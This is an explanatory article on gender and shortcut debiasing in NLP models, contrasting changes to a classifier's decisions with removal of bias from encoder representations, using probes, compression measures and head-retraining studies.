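# Debiasing a model's task behaviour versus removing bias from its learned representations

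## What does it mean to say that a model's representations contain bias?

A machine learning model represents each text or image as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes everything else from it. Models learn these representations from very large collections of human writing and pictures, so the vectors contain information and stereotypes about social groups. Debiasing methods try to reduce this bias, either by correcting the model's decisions on one task or by changing the representations themselves. A model that makes fair decisions on one task can still have biased information in its vectors that affects a later task.

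Occupation prediction is a common test case. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering twenty-eight occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. One classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women.

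That classifier represented each biography with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 if it does not, so the 16.5-point gap arose without a neural network. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried averaging ready-made word vectors and training a neural network. In all three cases, the fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifier did on its women relative to its men (correlations of 0.82 to 0.86).

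### Encoder and head

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, write a text classifier as two functions, one inside the other:

prediction = f(g(x))

The encoder g maps the input x to a representation h = g(x). The classification head f, which is usually small, turns h into a decision. The simplest head has one weight vector per occupation, takes the dot product of each vector with h, and converts the results into probabilities.

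Developers usually pretrain the encoder g to learn general-purpose representations, then fine-tune it on a particular task, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) describe in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. Pretraining might consist of predicting missing words in a very large body of text. For fine-tuning, developers attach a new head f and continue training on labelled examples of the task, such as sorting job applications. This normally changes both g and f, though developers can also freeze g and train only f. Many downstream tasks can share one pretrained encoder, and the people building models for those tasks may know little about the encoder's training data.

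If the head f gives zero weight to some direction in the encoder's output h, its decisions don't depend on that direction. But h still has a component along that direction, and a different head can give it weight.

### Three claims in one phrase

"The representation is biased" can mean that the vector encodes group information, so that someone could use it to predict a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend). It can also mean that the vector carries a stereotyped association, a learned link between a group and a trait or role, such as women and nursing. Or it can mean that the model's decisions use the group information or the association.

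Suppose an encoder uses one coordinate of h for gender, with +1 for a biography that contains "she" and −1 for one that contains "he". It was trained on text in which women and men appear equally often in every job, so the word "nurse" on its own gets 0 in that coordinate. The vector reveals a person's gender but encodes no stereotype about nurses. A translation system may need that gender information to choose the right pronoun.

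If the same encoder is trained on ordinary web text, "nurse" might get +0.6 on the gender coordinate and "surgeon" −0.5, because of the words they tend to appear near. The vectors then contain the association, but its effect depends on the head. A head that sorts biographies by country doesn't need the gender coordinate and can give it zero weight. A head that predicts occupations, trained on data in which most nurses are women, will probably use it. Real encoders tend to spread such information over many coordinates, which makes it harder to find, but its effect still depends on the head.

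Experiments also show that models can pick up information incidentally, even when it is useless for their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which one property of the text was random noise with respect to the task. The model still encoded the property well enough for a second classifier to predict it considerably above chance.

Changing a gender cue and checking whether the decision changes gives better evidence that a model uses gender information. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and left everything else unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the representation. Even after they deleted the gendered words, a separate classifier still predicted gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as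 "husband" and "mother" served as proxies, features that predict a protected attribute without being one.

A model can also use gender information without producing unequal results. For some occupations, the neural network gave weight to the word "women" although its success rates for the two genders hardly differed. This observation comes from attention weights, internal scores that are only indirect evidence of use. Still, a cue can help the model classify some women correctly and cause it to misclassify others, so its overall success rate for women may barely change.

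### The association test

The usual measure of stereotyped association adapts a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with the closeness of word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of attribute words, say A = {man, male, …} and B = {woman, female, …}. The score of a word w is

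s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If "engineer" has a mean cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.18 with the female words, its score is 0.12, meaning it is closer on average to the male words.

The full test compares two sets of target words, such as technical jobs and caring jobs. The effect size d is the mean score of the first set minus the mean score of the second, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. To get a p-value, the test randomly reshuffles the target words between the two sets many times and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

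Caliskan and colleagues tested word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and found that male names were more associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of d = 1.81. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The human version of this test gave 0.72, but the two figures are not on the same scale because the "subjects" in WEAT are words rather than people.

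In one study, the gender lean of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. A good deal of what such tests pick up is therefore an accurate record of the labour market. That record does harm when a system applies the average to an individual, as when a tool has to judge whether a particular woman is a surgeon.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. A single d also does not show where the difference comes from. The same value can arise when male names are associated with career and female names with family, or when both are associated with career but male names more strongly. WEAT also assumes one fixed vector per word, whereas encoder language models such as RoBERTa produce a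 new vector for a word in every sentence. Orgad and colleagues, who use RoBERTa in their experiments, therefore use CEAT, a contextual version of WEAT that combines effect sizes across contexts.

### Probes and compression

To find encoded group information, researchers freeze the encoder, compute h for many texts, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from h. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its problems. The first is that an accuracy of, say, 88% is hard to interpret without a baseline, since even randomly initialised encoders can give fairly good scores.

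A probe can also memorise. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech, and another predicted tags they had assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. On the lowest layer, the probes scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The random tags follow no pattern in the language, so the second probe must have memorised which tag went with each word.

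Their remedy is to count the effort as well as the result. Imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With no learning at all this costs

L_unif = |D| log K

bits, where |D| is the number of examples, K the number of possible labels, and the logarithm has base 2. The "online code" does better by learning on the way:

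1. Alice sends a tiny first block of labels at full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block.
3. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's help. A label costs −log p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, so good predictions are cheap.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

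The total is L_online. Mendelson and Belinkov divide one by the other to get the compression:

C = L_unif / L_online

For 10,000 biographies and two genders, L_unif is 10,000 bits. If the online code needs 2,500 bits, then C = 4. Extractability is how easily a probe can read a property from the vectors. When a property is easy to read, the probe predicts it well after a few examples, which shortens the online code and raises C. On the ELMo layer where the probe had been more accurate on the random tags, compression was 29.5 for the real tags and 16.87 for the random ones.

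Compression needs a baseline too. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 10.12 for gender in biographies with pretrained RoBERTa, and 5.61 with a RoBERTa with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about men and women, but it presumably passes on some trace of words like "she". Mendelson and Belinkov give 1 as the lower limit of C. In practice C can fall below 1, because encoding the labels with a confidently wrong probe can take more bits than encoding them without a probe. Orgad and colleagues report values of 0.83 and 0.96 in another experiment.

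The probes in the two experiments predicted different things. The biography probe predicted the gender of the person described, so a high C indicates encoded group information. In the second task, coreference resolution, a model works out which person a pronoun refers to. The probe for that task received the vector of a profession word, from a sentence with the pronouns masked, and predicted whether the profession was stereotypically male or female. A high C there indicates a stereotyped association. The formula is the same in both cases, so interpreting C requires knowing which labels the probe had to predict.

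A probe can also seem to detect a concept when it is detecting a correlated feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment on artificial text in which the representation did not contain the concept at all. When the concept was unrelated to the main task, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the experimenters made the two more correlated, because the probe was using the task feature instead. A gender probe on biographies could likewise score well by detecting occupations held mostly by women, such as nursing. De-Arteaga and colleagues guarded against this by using equal numbers of women and men from each occupation.

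Finally, a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that later layers may never use the decoded property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the model. Evidence is mixed on how well the ease of extracting a property predicts whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites one study in which more easily extracted properties were associated with matching behaviour, and another in which the features that probes extracted best were not the ones that mattered in fine-tuning.

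### Gaps in decisions

Measures of behaviour start from the true positive rate, which is the share of a group's actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The true positive rate gap is the difference in this rate between two groups, here 54.5% − 71% = −16.5 points for women. The false positive rate is the share of non-surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compares two broader standards. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

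Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Two classifiers draw up shortlists, with these invented counts:

| Classifier | Group | Qualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, shortlisted | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| P | Women | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
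| Q | Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Q | Women | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44% | 80% | 20% |

Classifier P satisfies demographic parity because it shortlists half of each group. But it passes over half of the qualified women and shortlists unqualified women in their place, and its true positive rate gap is −30 points. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits this and that it can rule out a perfect classifier, which here would shortlist 50% of the men and 40% of the women. Classifier Q satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

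Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it assumes the label "qualified" is correct. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a hiring model trained on human ratings of candidates. The model favours men, and adding more data on women does not help, because the ratings themselves are biased. A model could match those ratings equally well for men and women and still reproduce the raters' prejudice in its shortlist.

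Each occupation has its own gap, so Orgad and colleagues summarize the gaps by either summing their absolute values or correlating them with the share of women in each occupation. They also report "independence" and "separation", which apply the ideas of demographic parity and equalized odds to the model's output probabilities.

Hardt and colleagues call their standards "oblivious" because they depend only on the group, the true outcome and the prediction. An auditor can therefore check them without examining the model's internals, and two models with identical decisions get identical scores, whatever their vectors contain. Researchers use "extrinsic" for bias in a model's decisions on a downstream task and "intrinsic" for bias measured in the model itself, for example by WEAT or compression. Intrinsic and extrinsic scores often disagree.

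### Representational and allocative harm

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, from people because of their group. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. "Representational" refers here to the portrayal of people, not to a model's internal vectors. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" differently, to mean that a training sample has too few members of some group.

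Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, sorted 146 papers on bias in language technology by the harms that motivated them and the harms their methods addressed. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite unmeasured effects on later systems, such as CV screening, as their justification. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that stereotyping is harmful in its own right, so work on it needs no such justification. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) takes a similar view and adds that representational harms often contribute to allocative ones.

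A stereotyped association inside a vector is not yet a harm of either kind. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does from its effect in the world. On their account, representational harm arises when an output helps entrench a social hierarchy. Their definition of stereotyping covers flattering generalisations as well as hostile ones. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman could do representational harm without deciding who gets a job, and a true positive rate gap would not measure that harm.

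### Where one can intervene

There are six points between the raw text and the decision at which a developer can act:

1. Pretraining data: filter or rewrite the text before training, for instance by adding copies of sentences with the group terms swapped (counterfactual data augmentation).
2. Training objective: keep the text, but penalise the encoder during training whenever a second network manages to predict gender from h.
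3. Finished representation: edit h after training so that a probe can no longer read the attribute (concept erasure), or train the encoder further to remove an association (unlearning).
4. Task data: delete names and pronouns from the fine-tuning examples, balance the genders within each occupation, or add swapped copies at this stage.
5. Head: constrain f so that it does not rely on gender.
6. Output: leave the model alone and adjust its decisions. Hardt and colleagues do this with a separate score threshold for each group, which requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision.

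Setting a new threshold or training a new head on a frozen encoder does not change h. The effect of changing the task data is harder to predict, because fine-tuning adjusts f and g together to fit the new examples, and the usual training objective rewards correct answers regardless of whether f or g changed.

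## What does debiasing a task change inside the model?

Some methods for debiasing a task leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Others update the encoder and the head together, but the representations can still encode gender.

### Which parameters each method can alter

Scrubbing, balancing and counterfactual data augmentation all edit the task data. Scrubbing deletes first names, pronouns and words such as "husband" or "Mrs". Balancing the genders within each occupation can mean dropping examples (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling). About 15% of the software engineers in the biographies dataset are women, so out of 1,000 engineers, subsampling would keep the 150 women and 150 of the men. Oversampling would keep everyone and repeat the women's biographies until there were 850. Counterfactual data augmentation pairs "The surgeon finished her shift" with "The surgeon finished his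 shift" and gives both the same label.

Scrubbing removes explicit gender cues such as "she" from the text, but it doesn't change the correlation between gender and occupation in the data. If most nurses in the data are women, any remaining proxy for being a woman still helps to predict "nurse". Balancing leaves "she" in the text but makes it useless for predicting the job. Counterfactual augmentation does the same for every word on its swap list, but a term that isn't on the list, such as the name of a women's college, keeps any correlation it had with the label.

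A second family of methods changes how much each example counts. The developer first trains a deliberately weak "bias model" that can learn little except the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov used several kinds, including a model that sees only one sentence of a pair, a network with 4.4 million parameters in place of BERT's 110 million, and a full-size BERT trained on no more than 3,000 examples. Debiased focal loss then trains the main model with

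loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example on which p_b = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one on which p_b = 0.3 gets 0.49, so the harder example counts 49 times as much. Product of experts adds the two models' log-probabilities, turns the sum back into probabilities and trains on those. Where the bias model is already right, little error is left for the main model to learn from. Confidence regularisation trains a teacher model, tones down its predictions on examples the bias model finds easy, and trains a new model to imitate the result. In all three, developers discard the bias model afterwards and use the main model alone.

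Worst-group training needs group labels instead of a bias model. It chooses the weights θ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ = argmin max over groups k of (average loss in group k)

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapts this idea to fine-tuning BERT-type models, with groups defined by the demographic characteristics a sentence mentions. Like the bias-model methods, it can change every weight in the network, though the loss is still computed from predictions rather than the representations.

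Last-layer retraining works on the head alone. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer and reset that layer.
3. Retrain it on examples held out from the first stage.

In the original version, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, the held-out set contains equally many examples from every group. The method assumes that the encoder has already learned both the useful and the misleading features, and that the old head gave the misleading ones too much weight. Hill and colleagues tested several explanations for why the method works and concluded that it is mostly because the held-out data has better group balance. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement when that data was as unbalanced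 as the original training set.

Retraining only the last layer works about as well as methods that train the whole network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) collects earlier results for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually match their species, last-layer retraining reached 92.9% and worst-group training of the full network reached 91.4%. On a hair-colour task with celebrity faces, last-layer retraining reached 88.3% and full-network training 88.9%. Last-layer retraining doesn't alter the encoder, so good worst-group accuracy is not evidence that the encoder has changed.

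| Method | What the developer changes | Encoder | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, balancing, counterfactual augmentation | Task data | Can change, unless frozen | Changes |
| Debiased focal loss, product of experts, confidence regularisation | Weight or target of each example | Can change | Changes |
| Worst-group training | Loss function | Can change | Changes |
| Last-layer retraining | Data for the head | Fixed | Changes |
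| Output thresholds | Cut-off for a positive decision | Fixed | Fixed |

### A representation with two numbers

Suppose an encoder turns each job application into two numbers, (s, g), where s is skill and g is gender (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman). A biased head computes the score s + 0.8g. A man and a woman who both have s = 0.5 then get scores of 1.3 and −0.3.

One remedy is to keep the head and use a cut-off of 1.3 for men and −0.3 for women, which admits anyone with a skill of at least 0.5. Another is to train a new head that scores applicants on s alone, so that both applicants get 0.5. Neither remedy changes their vectors, which are still (0.5, +1) and (0.5, −1).

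Now another team takes over the encoder and trains its own head, score = a·s + b·g, on old decisions that followed the biased rule. The two applicants give it two equations:

0.5a + b = 1.3
0.5a − b = −0.3

Adding the two equations gives a = 1, and subtracting them gives b = 0.8, so two examples are enough to restore the old bias in full. A real head can relearn bias in the same way, but it needs more data because real labels are noisy and real vectors have hundreds of coordinates. If the encoder had dropped g, both applicants would have the same vector, and any head would have to give them the same score. The score that minimizes squared error against 1.3 and −0.3 is 0.5.

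The example also suggests why fine-tuning may leave g where it is. Training adjusts the encoder by computing how the loss would change if each coordinate changed. For the gender coordinate this is

∂loss/∂g = (∂loss/∂score) × b

Once the head's weight b reaches zero, the whole product is zero and the loss stops acting on that coordinate. Early in fine-tuning, b is not yet zero, and training can reduce the bias by shrinking b, the gender signal in the encoder, or both. The encoder's coordinates also share weights, so updates meant for s can disturb g. How much of the gender signal remains in a real network has to be measured.

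### Shortcuts in language-understanding data

Mendelson and Belinkov made such measurements for the bias-model methods, studying shortcuts in datasets rather than social biases. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. When the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, the answer is usually "entails", so a model can do well by checking for overlap. This shortcut fails on a pair such as "The lawyer beside the judge slept" and "The judge slept". The HANS test set consists of overlapping pairs. The informative score is the accuracy on those where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

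They fine-tuned BERT on two inference datasets, SNLI (about 570,000 pairs) and MNLI (about 430,000), and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of about 180,000 claims with evidence. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary version and several debiased ones, with five random seeds. Then they trained linear probes on the encoders to detect the shortcuts. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise ("subsequence"), another whether all the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise ("overlap"), and a third whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "no" or "never", which often goes with contradiction in these datasets.

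The results for the subsequence shortcut on MNLI include these:

| Model | Compression of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, hand-made overlap features | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, tiny bias model trained alongside | 4.7 | 57.6% |

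Ordinary fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to extract than it was in the pretrained model, and every debiasing method on MNLI made it easier still. The method that improved the answers most, debiased focal loss with a tiny bias model, also produced the highest compression. Within one method, raising γ from 1 to 4, which discounts easy examples more heavily, also increased compression. This comparison is more convincing than the one in the table because only the strength of the debiasing changes.

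The increase seems to be specific to the shortcuts. Nine probes for general linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, gave nearly the same compression for the debiased models as for ordinarily fine-tuned ones.

The paper's general claim, that stronger debiasing goes with more extractable bias, has less support. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated the gain in robustness with compression across models, separately for each shortcut and dataset. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.289 to 0.757. The seventh, for negation words on MNLI, was −0.257. Debiasing had hardly worked in that case, with accuracies on the hard test set between 75.6% and 77.8% against 76.7% for the ordinary model, so there was little gain in robustness to correlate with compression. Compression still rose, from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85.

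Each correlation rests on only six to eight models. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.811 with six models, 0.754 with seven and 0.707 with eight, and none of the seven correlations does. Several of the models are also variants of one method, so they are hardly independent. The pattern across datasets makes chance a less likely explanation, but the numbers cannot show how strong the relationship is.

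### Must a model represent a shortcut to discount it?

There is reason to expect the result for product of experts, because the main model has to correct for an overconfident bias model. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the bias model gives every overlapping pair a 90% chance of entailment, although only 70% of such pairs are entailed. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-odds, so the bias model contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while the correct total is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A main model with no other evidence would have to contribute −1.35 to overlapping pairs and not to others, which it can do only if its representations distinguish the two. If the bias model had given 70%, the main model's contribution would be zero and it could ignore overlap.

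Word overlap is also relevant to the task itself, whereas gender is irrelevant to assessing someone's skill. To work out that the judge in the example may have been awake, a model has to match the words of the two sentences and then compare their grammatical roles. A probe can probably detect overlap from the result of that matching. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that making shortcuts easier to extract is not necessarily bad, since the information may help a model generalise.

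The SNLI results show at least that a model can improve without the shortcut becoming more extractable. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a compression of 4.6 for overlap and 48.4% accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy to 62.0% while compression fell to 4.2, and one version of debiased focal loss reached 55.7% with a compression of 4.1. However, the pretrained model's compression was only 2.2, so the improved models still represented overlap clearly. None of the experiments produced a model that no longer represented the shortcut and also succeeded where the shortcut fails.

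In the two-number example, an encoder can treat the two applicants equally by outputting only s. A model that sorts biographies may likewise not need to represent gender. If so, a finding about word overlap is weak evidence about whether social debiasing must leave gender information in the model's representations.

### Retraining the head on biographies

Orgad and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on social bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies, using four versions of the training data: original, oversampled, subsampled and scrubbed. They measured the gaps and the compression of gender, then froze each encoder and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced data. If debiasing had removed what a head needs to discriminate, the model should stay fair with the new head.

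The table gives two summaries of the true positive rate gaps, their correlation with the share of women in each occupation and the sum of their absolute values. A correlation near 1 means the classifier recognises women best in jobs where women are common. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Training data for the encoder | Gender compression | Gap correlation before → after retraining the head | Sum of gaps before → after |
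|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |

Subsampling at first appeared to reduce bias in the decisions far more than any other method, but most of that bias returned with the new head. Its effect on compression was small and not statistically significant. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing because the bias in the decisions falls while the biased content stays in the representations. Oversampling did little to reduce bias in the decisions and roughly doubled compression. One explanation they offer is that repeating the same few women's biographies encourages a model to learn correlations with gender.

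They also isolated the role of the head by training only a linear head on the pretrained RoBERTa, which had not been fine-tuned and has a gender compression of 10.12. The gap correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with subsampled data, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. So a head can make much fairer decisions from representations full of gender information, provided its training data are balanced. Scrubbing the head's data had almost no effect (0.81), which suggests that the benefit of scrubbing depends on changing the encoder.

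Even after scrubbing, a probe could predict gender from the representations with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original biographies. Part of that drop may come from the deleted words rather than any change in the encoder. To find the remaining signal, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on the scrubbed biographies, deleted the most predictive words and repeated the process. Many of these words were related to jobs held mostly by one gender, but some distinguished men from women in the same job. In nurses' biographies, "midwife" and "faculty" predicted women, while "emergency" and "president" predicted men. Scrubbing leaves such gender-correlated words in the data, whereas subsampling weakens their link to the job.

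### What the retraining test establishes

The new head learned from biased data, so it is unsurprising that some bias returned. The test measures how much protection the earlier debiasing gives if someone reuses the model and trains another head on unbalanced data. The subsampled model did have smaller gaps with its original head, and the test does not contradict that.

The headline measure doesn't favour the scrubbed model either. After retraining, the scrubbed model's gap correlation was 0.71 and the subsampled model's was 0.70. The scrubbed model "hardly moved" largely because scrubbing had hardly improved it, from 0.76 to 0.70. On this measure alone, subsampling did better than scrubbing with the original head and no worse with a new one.

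Orgad and colleagues reply that compression predicted how much bias would return. Taken literally, this claim does not match their figures. The gap correlation rose by 0.38 in the subsampled model and by 0.08 in the oversampled one, though the oversampled model had more than twice the compression. The subsampled model started with a lower correlation, so it had more room to rise. Compression better predicts how biased a model is after retraining, since the four models then rank in the same order by sum of gaps as by compression, from scrubbed to oversampled.

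The other metrics mostly support this weaker claim. After retraining, the scrubbed model had the lowest value on eight of the paper's nine measures of bias for this task, all except the gap correlation. The difference is largest for "sufficiency", which compares the true occupations of women and men who received the same prediction. On this measure, where 0 means no difference, the scrubbed model scored 5.2, the subsampled one 8.4, the undebiased one 9.7 and the oversampled one 10.9.

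False positive rates do not follow the pattern. The subsampled model had the smallest summed gap in these rates before retraining (0.030) and the largest afterwards (0.081), followed by the oversampled model (0.068). Orgad and colleagues suggest that gender is only one part of the bias in a representation, and that compression does not capture others, such as a link between a particular name and a profession.

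Across all seeds, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the gap correlation before retraining and 30% after it. The share rose from 20% to 57% for sufficiency but fell from 35% to 5% for the summed false positive gap. The relationships were weaker with another encoder, DeBERTa, at 12% for the gap correlation after retraining and 25% for sufficiency. CEAT, the contextual version of WEAT, was a worse indicator than compression and did not distinguish between the four RoBERTa models. Compression is therefore a useful warning sign when choosing between encoders, but it is too weakly related to bias in the model's decisions to replace measuring that bias directly.

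### A case where the encoder did change

The results were different for coreference resolution. Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa-based systems on a general corpus and tested them on sentence pairs in which a pronoun refers to someone in a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical job. They measured bias as the difference between the two kinds of sentence in F1, a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 100.

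Counterfactual augmentation reduced this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points and the compression of the stereotyped association from 1.98 to 1.50. When a new head was trained on the original data, the difference rose to 3.7, compared with 6.1 for the undebiased system after the same retraining. Combining augmentation with the removal of names kept it at 2.9. Roughly half of the improvement, or slightly more, was therefore in the encoder and remained after the head was retrained. F1 on the general test set rose from 76.4 to 77.2.

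Removing names alone did not reduce the bias. Compression rose slightly, and after retraining this system had the largest F1 difference of any system, at 7.4 points. Compression and bias scores were much more closely related than they were for the biographies, with compression accounting for 82% of the variation in the F1 difference before retraining and 71% after it.

It is hard to say why augmentation affected the encoder while subsampling mostly did not, because Orgad and colleagues did not try both on the same task. The probes for the two tasks also measure different things, so augmentation may have weakened the stereotype without making a person's gender any harder to detect in the encoder's representations.

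Developers can also apply counterfactual augmentation before any task training, by continuing a pretrained model's general training on swapped text. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) did this with BERT and GPT-2 in *What Changed?* and traced where the models had changed. They gave a model a prompt such as "The engineer said that" and measured how the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word shifted when they replaced "engineer" with "woman". They then measured each neuron's contribution to the shift by letting the replacement act through that neuron alone while holding the rest of the network fixed. The neurons that differed most from the original model were in the first two layers. Attention heads, the components that pass information between words, also gave different weights to gendered terms.

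Whether the change reduced bias depended on the metric. After augmentation, BERT preferred the stereotypical version in 55.3% of sentence pairs, down from 57.3%, where 50% would be neutral. But its score on one sentence-level version of WEAT rose from 0.94 to 1.24, which indicates more bias.

### Later tests

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, repeated the head-retraining test on images. The task was to predict from a photograph whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the training data included few blond men. A network with worst-group training reached 86.3% accuracy on its worst group. When they froze its encoder and trained a new head on the standard biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got from an ordinarily trained encoder with a new head. A probe could tell men from women with 92.5% accuracy. Worst-group training can change the encoder,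 but here the resulting encoder did little better with a head trained on biased data than one that had not been debiased.

New heads trained on group-balanced data reached about 79% to 84% with every encoder. As with the biographies, the same representation supported either a fair or an unfair head, depending on the data used to train the head.

Deng and colleagues also added a penalty that acts directly on the representations. For each hair colour, it pulls the men's average vector towards the women's. Together with worst-group training, it raised the score with a fresh biased head from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2%, so it gave partial protection. They caution that a fresh head can also do badly for other reasons, such as differences in optimisation, and that the drop does not prove the original head relied on gender.

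*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured gender compression, which indicates how easily gender can be extracted, in each layer of the text encoders BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a newer encoder for document search. Gender was easiest to extract from the final layer in all of them. Debiasing after pretraining barely helped. Continued training on counterfactual data reduced the larger BERT's final-layer compression from 23.1 to 20.3. Extra dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the smaller BERT's from 23.5 to 24.6. Using counterfactual data during pretraining had a much larger effect. These results are consistent with Jeoung and Diesner's, since a method can change the first layers and still leave gender easy to extract from the last.

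Fine-tuning on the biographies without debiasing sharply lowered gender compression, in many cases below that of randomly initialised networks fine-tuned the same way. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the head. Orgad and colleagues also saw compression drop, from 10.12 in pretrained RoBERTa to 4.12 after fine-tuning on the original data, but the fine-tuned model still had a gap correlation of 0.76. Evidently, either the remaining gender information was enough to bias its decisions, or the decisions relied on proxies that a gender probe does not measure well. Gandhi and colleagues state that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias. This is compatible with a fall in extractability, because a model can rely on gender more while representing it less clearly.

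Tests on more recent generative models tend to measure either behaviour or representations, but not both. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways to debias Mistral-7B on a task where it inferred emotions from captions about men or women. The paper reports that prompting did not remove the association between gender and predicted emotion, while after fine-tuning a statistical test detected no association. The fine-tuning used small matrices added to the attention layers and the output layer, so it could have altered the internal representations as well as the final step. Because the test measured only the model's answers, it doesn't show which of these changed.

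*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of language models while they wrote out their reasoning, a technique that changes no weights. Outside the earliest layers, the probes could generally predict whether the model would pick a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Written reasoning made the answers harder to predict in two of the models, Qwen-7B and QwQ, but had no consistent effect overall. These probes predict the model's answer rather than a person's gender, so their accuracy can't be compared with the compression figures for the biographies.

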